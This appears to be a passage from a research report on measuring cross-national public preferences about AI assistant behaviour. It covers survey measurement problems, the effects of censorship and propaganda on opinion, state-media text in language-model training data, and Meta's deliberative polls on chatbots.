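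The Chinese answers about whether AI needs regulation were also unusually close together, with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.47 in the United Kingdom and 1.97 in India. This can change which country appears more supportive. When Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for age, education and several attitudes, Chinese respondents scored about 0.3 points lower than British ones on the seven-point scale but were more likely to answer 5 or above, which counts as agreement. The second result is less certain. A country where many people choose 5 or 6 can have more supporters but a lower average than one where answers spread out between 3 and 7.

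A habit of agreeing with statements could also affect the AI Index results. Ipsos asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements. People in Japan were among the least likely to agree, while people in Indonesia and China often agreed at very high rates. But a general tendency to agree cannot explain all the answers. If Chinese respondents agreed with whatever they read, they would also have said that AI makes them nervous, and fewer than half did. Some of their optimism is therefore specific to AI, or to what they think they should say about it.

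Pollsters can check whether people tend to agree with any statement by asking about a norm and its opposite. Suppose 70 per cent agree that an assistant should discuss politics when asked, and 55 per cent agree that it should refuse. At least 25 per cent then agree with both. Averaging support for the norm (70 per cent) with rejection of its opposite (45 per cent) gives 57.5 per cent, which removes the effect of this habit if it raises agreement with both statements equally. A researcher could instead subtract each respondent's average rating from all of that respondent's answers, but this also removes the real enthusiasm of people who like most of the proposals.

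### The same word in two languages

Translation can shift an intercept without anyone noticing. If a survey includes the statement "An AI assistant should give fair answers", a French translator might write *des réponses justes*, but *juste* can mean either "fair" or "correct". A French speaker who reads it as "correct" will almost certainly agree. An English speaker may hesitate, wondering whether a fair answer about an election has to give every party equal space. The survey might then seem to show that French speakers care more about fairness, when many of them were thinking about accuracy.

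"Harmful" causes a different problem in Chinese. The literal translation, *yǒuhài*, is correct, but Chinese officials use "harmful information" for a category that includes political material as well as pornography. A respondent who agrees that an assistant should refuse harmful requests may be thinking of instructions for making a weapon, or of criticism of the Communist Party. A developer that reads her answer as support for a safety rule might use it to justify censorship she did not have in mind.

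Even "safety" is hard to translate into Chinese, because the usual word, *ānquán*, covers both safety and security. Lundgren and Tallberg had professionals translate their questionnaire, and the phrase "people's safety against AI harms" gives more context than the word alone. But the published questionnaire is in English, so readers cannot judge whether the Chinese version suggested protecting individuals from accidents or the country from threats.

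A common check is back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back. This catches plain mistakes but can miss double meanings. For example, *juste* may correctly come back as "fair", though it can also mean "correct". A better test is to ask a few people in each country to explain the question in their own words. Researchers can also give bilingual people one of the two versions at random. If those who read the French version agree more often, the wording is affecting the answers, although bilingual people may not read it exactly as others in their country do.

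People who speak the same language can also mean different things by the same word. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 replies from English speakers in 75 countries who had written instructions for how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and others wanted unpopular views as well. A survey that asked them whether AI should be truthful would have found a consensus and missed these differences, which matter to developers.

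Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite a study in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took accessibility to be about the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants thought of personalisation. Open answers are difficult too, because someone has to interpret each reply. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had two people classify the same sample of replies, and the two agreed only moderately.

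### Anchoring vignettes

One way to correct for people using a scale differently is to have everyone also rate the same invented example. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues set out this method, known as anchoring vignettes, in 2004. Suppose a survey asks how critical an AI assistant should be when a user asks it to describe the government's record, on a scale from 1 (not at all critical) to 7 (extremely critical). Ana and Bo, who live in different countries, both answer 4.

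The researcher then describes two assistants that have answered a question about hospitals:

- The first lists the government's policies and mentions one target that it missed.
- The second lists five failures, gives sources and concludes that the government has done badly.

Ana and Bo rate how critical each assistant was, using the same scale.

| | Own preference | First assistant | Second assistant | Position of own preference |
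|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 5 | Between the two |
| Bo | 4 | 5 | 7 | Below the first |

Ana and Bo both answered 4, but Ana wants more criticism than Bo does. Her 4 means she wants more than the first assistant gave and less than the second. Bo thinks that mentioning a single missed target already deserves a 5, so his 4 means he wants even less criticism than that.

The researcher now replaces each rating with a score for its position relative to the two examples: below the first (1), equal to the first (2), between the two (3), equal to the second (4) or above the second (5). Ana's score becomes 3 and Bo's becomes 1. If a respondent rates the first assistant as more critical than the second, her position may be ambiguous, and the researcher has to allow for several possible scores or leave her out.

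King and colleagues showed that this correction can reverse a comparison between countries. When they asked people how much say they had in government, Chinese respondents gave higher ratings than Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections. The order reversed when the ratings were measured against the vignettes, because many Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than that of an imaginary person with no political influence.

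The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for their own preferences, and that people in different countries see the same amount of criticism in each vignette. The second assumption is doubtful if a missed hospital target is ordinary news in one country and a scandal in another. Vignettes also do not correct for fear. Someone may rate the two assistants honestly, since she is only describing them, and then understate her own preference to be safe. The correction would treat her caution as a real wish for a milder assistant.

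### Making people choose

Conjoint experiments avoid rating scales when they ask people to choose between two proposals. A respondent who would rate every proposal 6 and one who would rate every proposal 3 both have to pick one from each pair, so a general tendency to agree cannot create a preference for one feature.

Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026), in *Elections Without Constraints?*, used this design to find out what people value about democracy. Direct questions about democracy are a poor guide, because most people say they support it and don't have to give anything up by saying so. Neundorf and colleagues showed more than 35,000 people in 32 countries, half of them authoritarian, pairs of imaginary countries and asked which they would rather live in. The imaginary countries differed in elections, civil liberties, limits on the leader's power, prosperity, crime, gender equality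 and ethnic diversity.

Neundorf and colleagues found that people in democracies and autocracies alike consistently gave free and fair elections high priority. They cared less about limits on a leader's power, especially when the alternative was greater prosperity. Different rating habits could not easily have produced this pattern, because respondents gave no ratings in this task. The finding is also a reason not to assume that people under nonliberal institutions have unusual priorities.

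People's choices still depend on what they think the features mean. A Dane who reads "free and fair elections" may think of elections that have removed governments, while someone in an electoral autocracy may think of the elections that state television describes that way. Both may choose the country with elections but mean different things by it. The word "innovation" in Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals has the same problem. They tried to reduce it by describing the benefits and risks of AI in similar detail before each set of choices, but people could still interpret those descriptions differently.

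Choices also measure only relative preference. Suppose people in one country would be happy with either of two proposals and people in another would hate both. If 60 per cent in each country choose the safer one, the experiment gives the same result for both countries. Lundgren and Tallberg could tell that most of their respondents did not hate the alternatives, because even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint. But this information comes from the rating scale, with all its problems. A researcher studying a norm for AI behaviour may need both choices and ratings, because a developer has to know whether people will accept a default, not only whether they prefer it to one alternative.

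### People who change their answers

Some of the difference between two countries may come from people who would have answered differently a few minutes later. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-choice question twice in one survey, with similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0 per cent of respondents changed their answer. If everyone had answered at random, the figure would have been 50 per cent.

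Respondents were probably not changing their answers deliberately. In an earlier study with a similar design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeated question. As early as 1948, between 11 and 33 per cent of people in an American survey gave a different answer about their vote when asked again a month later. Jenke and King rewrote four questions to meet modern standards, but this made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers. They conclude that much of the inconsistency comes from randomness in how humans make decisions, not from bad questions or a lack of opinions.

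How often people change their answers when asked again varies with the question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that people who repeatedly chose between the same patients were consistent 96.1 per cent of the time in one study and 93.1 per cent in another. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Jenke and King found almost no instability when they asked people their gender, but more than 50 per cent on a seven-point question about environmental regulation. Questions about AI could fall almost anywhere in this range, because weighing transparency against solidarity in a medical AI is much harder than choosing between a polite and a rude assistant.

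Random mistakes do not simply cancel out in a yes-or-no survey. Suppose 80 per cent of people in one country and 60 per cent in another support a norm, and every respondent has the same chance of giving the wrong answer each time. If 23 per cent change their answers when asked again, about 13 per cent of answers must be wrong on each occasion. The survey will record roughly 72 per cent support in the first country and 57 per cent in the second, because mistakes push both figures towards 50. Under these assumptions,

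recorded gap = true gap × √(1 − 2 × share who change their answer)

With 23 per cent, the square root is about 0.73, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as about 15. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not restore the missing 5 points.

Noise can also make two countries appear to differ when they do not. Suppose 70 per cent of people in both countries support the norm, but 10 per cent change their answers when asked again in one country and 35 per cent do in the other. The survey will record support of about 68 and 61 per cent. That 7-point difference could easily lead a developer to think the two publics disagree.

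Such differences in noise are plausible because samples vary in age. PPC Land reports that, in Jenke and King's data, instability was 11 percentage points lower among the oldest respondents than among the youngest. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 47 per cent of Indian respondents were under 35, compared with 24 per cent of Germans. Attention may vary as well. In India, 53 per cent of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions, compared with 29 per cent in South Africa.

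Noise alone is unlikely to explain why people in India and China put so little weight on safety. Suppose they cared as much about it as the British, and 23 per cent of British respondents would change their answers if asked again. For noise to reduce the Indian result from 22 points to 3, about 49.5 per cent of Indian respondents would have to change theirs, close to the 50 per cent expected if they answered at random. Such respondents would show almost no preference about anything, yet Indian respondents leaned towards international regulation by 5.4 points, more than the British did.

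Chinese respondents preferred government authority to technology firms by 10.5 points, the strongest such preference in the study, and they passed the attention test more often than the British. Lundgren and Tallberg also found much the same pattern when they included only people who passed. Therefore, neither random answers nor a habit of giving high ratings can explain the gap of about 21 points between the United Kingdom and China. People in the two countries may really have different priorities, but they may also have understood "safety" or "innovation" differently, or some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to choose against a goal their government promotes.

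Smaller gaps deserve much less attention. The United Kingdom scores 1.2 points higher than Germany on preference for safety, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 3 points, even before allowing for translation or unequal noise. This gap gives developers no good reason to set different defaults for British and German users.

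## What do censorship and propaganda do to the preferences themselves?

Two women in a country with controlled media tell a pollster that an AI assistant should not give critical accounts of the government's record. The first is afraid to say that she thinks the government has failed. The second has watched state television for years, has heard of no serious failure, and sees no use for such an account. If the pollster makes the survey truly anonymous, the first woman changes her answer, but the second keeps hers because it is what she thinks. To learn what she would think with other information, a researcher has to give people like her that information and ask them again.

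### An open internet for students in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang 2018), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019, describes an experiment of this kind. China blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and *The New York Times*, but people can reach them with software that gets around the block. In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing without mentioning this software. They set aside 331 who already used it and divided the others at random into four groups.

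| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| No free access | 185 students | 328 students |
| Free access for 18 months | 313 students | 650 students |

The software took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months. In the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that these sites often covered sensitive events differently. In the next two, they took four quizzes and earned $2.50 for each correct answer. They could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. A server recorded the foreign sites students visited through the software, and Chen and Yang surveyed all the groups again in May 2016 and April 2017.

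Free access by itself had very little effect. Only 55 per cent of the students who received it without encouragement activated it, while 86 per cent of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated the subscription within a week. Regular users of the software spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, with Google and YouTube at the top, but fewer than 5 per cent regularly visited foreign news sites. Some may have come across political news on Facebook or Twitter, where Chen and Yang could not see what students read.

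The quizzes changed this, although the newsletters did not. Students with access who had switched on the software began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on *The New York Times*, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. That is not much reading, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. The students' reading time also rose to 157 per cent above its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that the quizzes never mentioned.

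By April 2017, students with both access and encouragement differed from the others in several ways:

- They answered about 0.9 more questions correctly out of seven on recent censored events, but did no better on events that Chinese media had covered.
- They were 42 per cent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement. Almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of a protest that Chen and Yang had invented.
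- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and their rating of its political performance was 1.31 points lower.
- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent that year, about 0.9 points less than other students expected, even though accurate guesses earned a bonus.
- They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to report taking part in protests.

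Demand for open access also grew. When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent of these students paid to renew it, while fewer than 1 per cent of the control group bought it when offered the same price. Including those who intended to buy a different tool, 52 per cent of the students who had the free subscription were likely to keep their access.

The students were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because the 328 who received the encouragement but could not open the sites answered much like those who received nothing. Fear does not explain the students' original opinions either. A list experiment at the start, which concealed individual answers, estimated that 69.7 per cent did not completely trust the central government, and 68.9 per cent said so when asked directly. A test of this size could miss a gap of several points, but trust later fell too broadly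 for reduced caution alone to explain it. Many students changed their minds when they knew more.

Their new opinions were not always more accurate. Their average forecast for the Shanghai stock index was too low, and they overestimated American growth by more than the other students did. The experiment tested only one source of news, and a different newspaper might have changed their opinions differently. The participants were students at selective universities, and 24 per cent had dropped out of the study by the final survey. Chen and Yang think the effect on other Chinese citizens could be larger or smaller.

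### Available information that nobody reads

More than 99 per cent of the students knew that China censors the internet. Chen and Yang think that students avoided foreign news mainly because they underestimated how much they would learn from it. Serious fear of punishment was probably not the reason, since a payment of $2.50 would hardly have overcome it. Habit may also have played a part, since people tend to keep reading a newspaper once they are used to it. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association.

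Information also spread slowly between students. If a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculate that even if far more students had free access, most would remain uninformed without encouragement to use it.

An organiser who surveys people about AI therefore can't assume that they are informed because the facts are online. A link to background reading may do as little as the newsletters did, while a question that people can answer only after reading it may do more. (Whoever writes the reading then has influence over the result, a problem that deliberative polls share.)

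The same finding bears on support for the norm. A person who expects to learn nothing from uncensored news has little reason to want an assistant that provides it on request, and if she gets one, she may never ask. Low support for the norm in a country with censorship could mean that people dislike criticism of the government, or that they have never found out what they could learn from it.

### When people learn what others think

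Governments also influence opinions by publicizing their own popularity. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021. About two-thirds of Russians told pollsters at the time that they supported Vladimir Putin. This was a large majority but a low figure for him, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either way.

One group of respondents read that two-thirds of Russians supported the president and that this was a strong, stable majority. Another group read that "only" two-thirds supported him, the lowest level in recent years. A third group read neither statement. All three groups then said how much they supported him. The 2022 working paper by Buckley and colleagues gives the results for each survey.

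| Survey | Support with no message | Change after positive message | Change after negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020, face to face | 63% | −2 points | −8 points |
| June 2021, online | 52% | +1 | −6 |
| August 2021, online, by region | 56% | 0 | −11 |
| September 2021, face to face | 67% | −2 | −7 |
| August 2021, list experiment | 56% | −5 | −12 |

The positive message produced no statistically significant changes. Buckley and colleagues suggest that this is because people already believed the message. That can be only part of the explanation, because in December 2021 just 42 per cent of Russians thought most citizens supported the president.

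The negative message might have made people who had pretended to support Putin feel safer admitting that they did not, or it might have changed the minds of real supporters. In the first case, support would have fallen in the direct answers but not in the list experiment, where people had less reason to pretend. It fell by about the same amount in both, so Buckley and colleagues conclude that the change was sincere.

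The list experiment had a margin of error of about 8 points, so the sincere change could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 points, and some of the 11-point fall in support under direct questioning may still have come from people answering more candidly. People tend to undercount on long lists, but this is less of a problem here than in earlier Russian experiments because it should affect readers of either message about equally. Most of the shift was from "mainly support" to "mainly do not support", while the share who completely supported Putin hardly changed. The surveys measured support straight after people read the message, so they do not show how long the effect lasted.

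### Why early results should stay sealed

Buckley and colleagues did not study AI norms, but their result matters to anyone who publishes figures while people are still answering. Suppose again that 60 per cent of a country wants an assistant to give critical accounts of the government. In the first week, fear leads some supporters to hide their opinion, so the survey records 48 per cent and the organiser announces that only a minority supports the norm. If this news lowers real support by 8 points, as the negative message did in one of the Russian surveys, even a perfectly anonymous survey in the second week will find 52 per cent, because some people will have sincerely changed their minds.

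An organiser can avoid this by releasing nothing until everyone has answered. That is harder in a series such as Global Dialogues, which publishes each round before the next. A partial solution is to show earlier results to a random half of new participants and ask all of them what they think others believe. The difference between the halves shows how much publication moves opinion. This does not help if a government publishes its own figure in the meantime, although the organiser may be able to detect that from participants' guesses about others.

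Wording matters too. The two Russian messages gave the same figure, two-thirds, so an organiser who has to publish early should at least leave out words such as "only" and "strong".

### Persuasion or a display of power

Political scientists disagree about what propaganda is for. On one account, it persuades people that the government is good or that the alternatives are worse. Yang and Zhu, in *Twisted tongue*, call this soft propaganda, and include in it bad news about foreign countries that distracts from problems at home. On the other account, governments use crude slogans, known as hard propaganda, to show their strength, and it doesn't matter much whether anyone believes them.

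The political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) developed the second account for China. National propaganda is expensive, so a government that can afford it, and can make everyone sit through it, must have considerable resources. One of his examples is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the evening news on state television, which stayed the same despite many calls to modernise it. If the government were trying to persuade viewers, it would have good reason to make the programme more convincing. Huang found that political education courses generally did not persuade Chinese college students, but did make them believe that the government could maintain social control.

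A later survey experiment, Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, supports this. It showed people messages from a real Chinese campaign, which worsened their opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest. Propaganda can therefore keep people quiet without convincing them. *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (Huang and Cruz, 2022) suggests that people who are not persuaded may still choose not to protest if they think the propaganda has persuaded their neighbours.

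Each account makes different predictions about a survey on the critical-account norm in a country where official media praise the government.

| | If propaganda persuades | If propaganda only displays power |
|---|---|---|
| Private opinion of the norm | Mostly against it | Often in favour |
| Effect of more secrecy | Little change | Recorded support rises |
| Effect of new facts about the government | Support may rise | Little change, because people already doubt official news |
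| Effect of an official position on chatbots | Private opinions move towards it | Only public answers move towards it |

A person who thinks the government is all-powerful may expect it to block any assistant that criticises it, and so may sincerely prefer a timid assistant to none. No survey technique will reveal a secret wish for an assistant that criticises the government, because she has weighed the options and given that one up. Whether a developer should follow such a preference is a separate question.

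There is good evidence that people resist propaganda, including soft propaganda. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) found a steep rise in entertaining official content on Chinese media accounts between 2009 and 2023. In two large randomised experiments, this content did not increase people's emotional attachment to the government or their political knowledge, and it put off readers who wanted serious news. Yang and Zhu note that research finds propaganda builds support in normal times, but argue that both hard and soft propaganda have significant limits in a crisis.

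These results seem to conflict with the Beijing experiment, in which students who knew about censorship and were already sceptical still changed their opinions when they learned the missing facts. This may be because people can discount propaganda without being able to infer what has been censored. A viewer who distrusts a boastful report about hospitals, for example, still can't work out from it that an official has hidden an epidemic. Censorship may therefore distort answers about AI norms even in a country where few people believe the propaganda.

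### State media in the training data

People now get some of their information from AI assistants, which learn from text that governments help to write. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web pages for training language models, and found 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. They used an existing database to label each outlet as independent, like the BBC, or controlled by the government.

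State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, less than in 2013. Among state media pages, however, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent publishers stopped letting companies collect their pages, while controlled outlets still allowed it.

In smaller languages the shares are much larger. State media supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in the collection, and over half of those, or about one Uyghur page in ten, come from controlled outlets. State media make up 8.3 per cent of pages in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. A high share does not always indicate control, since the figure for Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7 per cent, all of it from independent broadcasters.

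For Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2 per cent, but they counted pages by web address. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for matching wording instead. They compared another open collection with articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted and articles from an official study app. At least 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with these, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. For documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocks official websites would miss most of this text.

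### How the answers change with the language

To see whether such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a model whose internal settings are public. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that it was a democratic country and not an autocracy. Other Chinese state news on similar topics and dates had a weaker effect, so training on news in Chinese does not alone explain the result.

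Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, shown in one language and without labels. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, the figure was about 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. When another AI model was the judge, it rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked produced the same pattern.

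Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably the models tended to describe its government in the local language compared with English. This is only a correlation, and text in a language may favour its speakers' government for other reasons, such as patriotism. But patriotism alone would not explain why the effect is stronger where the press is less free.

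The researchers ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, on models that companies have since replaced. Solomon Messing, one of the team, reports that newer models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media considerably more often than the older ones did. That suggests the text is still in the training data, although a model can memorize a slogan without producing answers that support it.

State media can also reach an assistant after its training, when it searches the web for an answer. Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media and had them answer questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners.

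### Rules about what a model may say

Governments can also regulate AI systems' answers directly. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model drew attention because its answers closely followed the government's political preferences. Such a rule can settle the critical-account norm before anyone asks the public. Even if a survey in China found that 60 per cent of people wanted critical accounts, a provider there would be unable to offer them.

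Direct rules are at least visible, and they apply only to companies the government can regulate. Influence through training data can also reach companies outside its control. OpenAI and Anthropic do not answer to China's Publicity Department, yet their models gave more favorable answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it.

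### Manipulated information in democracies

People in democracies also form opinions from manipulated information, some of it from abroad. In February 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, cites this network as a reason for filtering Russian text on certain topics out of the training data. Its other reason is that Russian law suppresses competing views, so the remaining text does not show what Russians would write if they were free to. But the developer then has to decide which opinions are propaganda, and the filter also removes text by Russians who sincerely hold those opinions.

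Democratic governments also control media. The database Li and colleagues used classes all the South African state media pages in their collection as controlled, although V-Dem rates South Africa a liberal democracy. In 2025, the database also moved the agency responsible for Voice of America, the American government's international broadcaster, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to earlier years, which makes media in those years look more controlled than they did at the time. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of English state media pages rises from 33 to 82 per cent instead of from 39 to 93.

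The difference between democracies and autocracies may be one of degree. Chen and Yang use a persuasion rate to compare their results with earlier research. This rate is the share of people without a given attitude who adopt it after exposure to a source. The median rate for their students was about 45 per cent, while the estimate for Fox News in the United States was 3 to 8 per cent. One likely reason is that American viewers have usually heard the other side already. The studies measured different attitudes, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that a new source matters most where people have few others.

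### A loop between models and opinions

If governments influence models and models influence people, a developer that consults the public could collect opinions that its own product helped to form. Suppose a woman in Turkmenistan asks an assistant in Turkmen about her government's record. The answer is flattering because much of the Turkmen text in the training data flatters the government. She concludes that there is little to criticise, and later says in a survey that assistants don't need to give critical accounts. The developer then adopts a milder default for her country, and the next model's answers are even more flattering.

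Evidence exists for some of the links in this loop, but not to the same standard for all of them.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State media text enters the training data | Li and colleagues and Waight and colleagues measured this in open collections; the evidence for commercial models is indirect |
| The text changes a model's answers | An experiment on Llama 2; a pattern across languages in commercial models |
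| The answers change users' opinions | Waight and colleagues cite research showing that AI can persuade, but did not test users themselves |
| Political opinions change answers about AI norms | Plausible, but neither Chen and Yang nor Buckley and colleagues asked how AI should behave |
| Answers about norms change a behaviour document | OpenAI and Anthropic have both made small changes after consulting the public |
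| The document changes a model's answers | Anthropic's 2023 experiment found some differences, using principles from Americans |

The strength of the whole loop depends on all the links together. Suppose that slanted answers first reduce support for the norm by 5 points, and that each trip around the loop causes a further fall equal to a fraction *r* of the previous one. As long as *r* is below 1,

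total fall = 5 / (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, support eventually drops by 10 points. If *r* is 0.1, it drops by about 5.6, and the loop adds little to the original drop. Since *r* is roughly the product of the links' strengths, one weak link is enough to keep *r* small.

A developer's choices affect *r*. If the developer sets a single default for the whole world, opinions in Turkmenistan barely influence it, so that part of the loop is weak. Setting a separate default for each country gives local opinion much more weight. This accommodates real differences between countries, but it also strengthens the loop where the government controls the news.

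The third and fourth links would be fairly easy to test together. A researcher could ask an assistant about a government's record in both the local language and English, translate the English answer into the local language, and show each respondent one of the two versions at random. If respondents who read the more flattering version then showed less support for critical accounts, the difference would measure how much a model's slant changes the opinions developers collect.

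## Does deliberation improve answers where speech is not free?

An ordinary survey records the opinions people have when they answer it. A deliberative poll first gives a random sample of people balanced information and time to discuss it. The American political scientist James Fishkin introduced the method in the 1990s to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it under good conditions. This could be especially useful where a government controls the news, since students in Chen and Yang's Beijing study changed their minds once they had a reason to read news the government blocked. But a deliberative poll asks people to discuss their opinions with strangers, which is risky in a country that punishes criticism.

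### The steps and what they assume

Suppose an organiser holds a deliberative poll on whether an AI assistant should give critical accounts of the government's record.

The organiser starts with a random sample because open meetings attract people who have a stake in the outcome. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) warns that officials in China may also mobilise people to support a decision the officials have already made. Random selection guards against both problems if people can safely decline the invitation. If they can't, some will come only because refusing looks suspicious.

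Everyone then answers a first survey, which lets the organiser measure how opinions change. If people hide their opinions at this stage, the organiser measures the change from the wrong starting point.

Next, participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, to make up for missing or one-sided information. A balanced briefing on the critical-account norm would need examples of government failures, which an organiser could not legally print in some countries.

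Participants discuss the briefing in small groups, with a moderator who keeps order and expresses no opinion. They hear views that their friends and relatives may not hold, if those who hold them dare to speak. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The answers can correct factual mistakes and fill gaps in the briefing, but only if someone is willing to ask the awkward questions and an expert is willing to answer them.

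Finally, participants answer the survey again in confidence. They don't have to reach agreement. Many organisers also survey a control group that takes no part in the discussions, to check whether opinions would have changed anyway.

Answers can change between the two surveys because people changed their opinions or because they became more or less open about them. In the imaginary country where 60 per cent support the norm and a third of supporters hide it, the first survey records 40 per cent. Suppose the discussions raise real support to 75 per cent, but half of supporters now hide their opinion because they have met people who might inform on them. The second survey records 37.5 per cent, and the organiser wrongly concludes that deliberation made the norm slightly less popular. The organiser could also mistake greater openness for a change of opinion. If real support stays at 60 per cent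 but only a sixth of supporters still hide it, because they found that others agreed with them, recorded support rises to 50 per cent.

Comparison with the control group cannot separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion, because the control group had neither. A third group that reads the briefing but does not discuss it would help show how much of the change comes from the discussion.

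### Chatbots in four democracies

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads, held a deliberative poll about chatbots over a weekend in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third said they were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did. Another 1,108 formed the control group. Participants discussed 38 proposals, with briefing materials that an advisory committee had checked.

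*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for each country. The table shows the percentage in favour of seven of the proposals before and after the discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
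| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows it is a chatbot | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Draw perspectives from the user's national organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68 | 51 → 62 |
| Draw perspectives from the user's national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 34 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
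| Cite the user's local media and national organisations, even against the chatbot maker's values | 67 → 62 | 68 → 71 | 69 → 75 | 58 → 64 |
| Allow an assistant to respond in ways, or on topics, that some people find offensive | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |

In all four countries, people became less willing to let a chatbot secretly use past conversations and more willing to allow it when users are informed and in control.

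The proposal about local media shows why a developer cannot simply apply such results elsewhere. All four countries are democracies, where local media often disagree with the government. A chatbot that cites them depends less on the values of an American company. In a country with controlled media, the same norm would make it repeat the government's opinions. The proposal about human rights offers some protection, but somebody would have to decide which national organisations violate those rights.

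Some of the growth in support probably came from people who first answered "don't know". In Germany, agreement that informational chatbots should be predictable rose by about 12 points, while "don't know" answers fell by about 11. This shift is a success if those people were undecided, but where people say "don't know" to avoid a dangerous question, a weekend of discussion may push them into giving the approved answer.

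### AI agents in less free countries

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), announced that the company would hold a similar forum in more countries. The forum took place in October 2024 and covered AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) confirms that the participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. V-Dem classifies India and Turkey as electoral autocracies and Saudi Arabia as a closed autocracy.

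Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants and a control group of 1,033 people. The participants averaged about 177 per country, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

Participants discussed 19 proposals in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. They wanted to actively choose whether an agent remembers their behaviour, and they wanted it to be open about the tasks it completes, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones.

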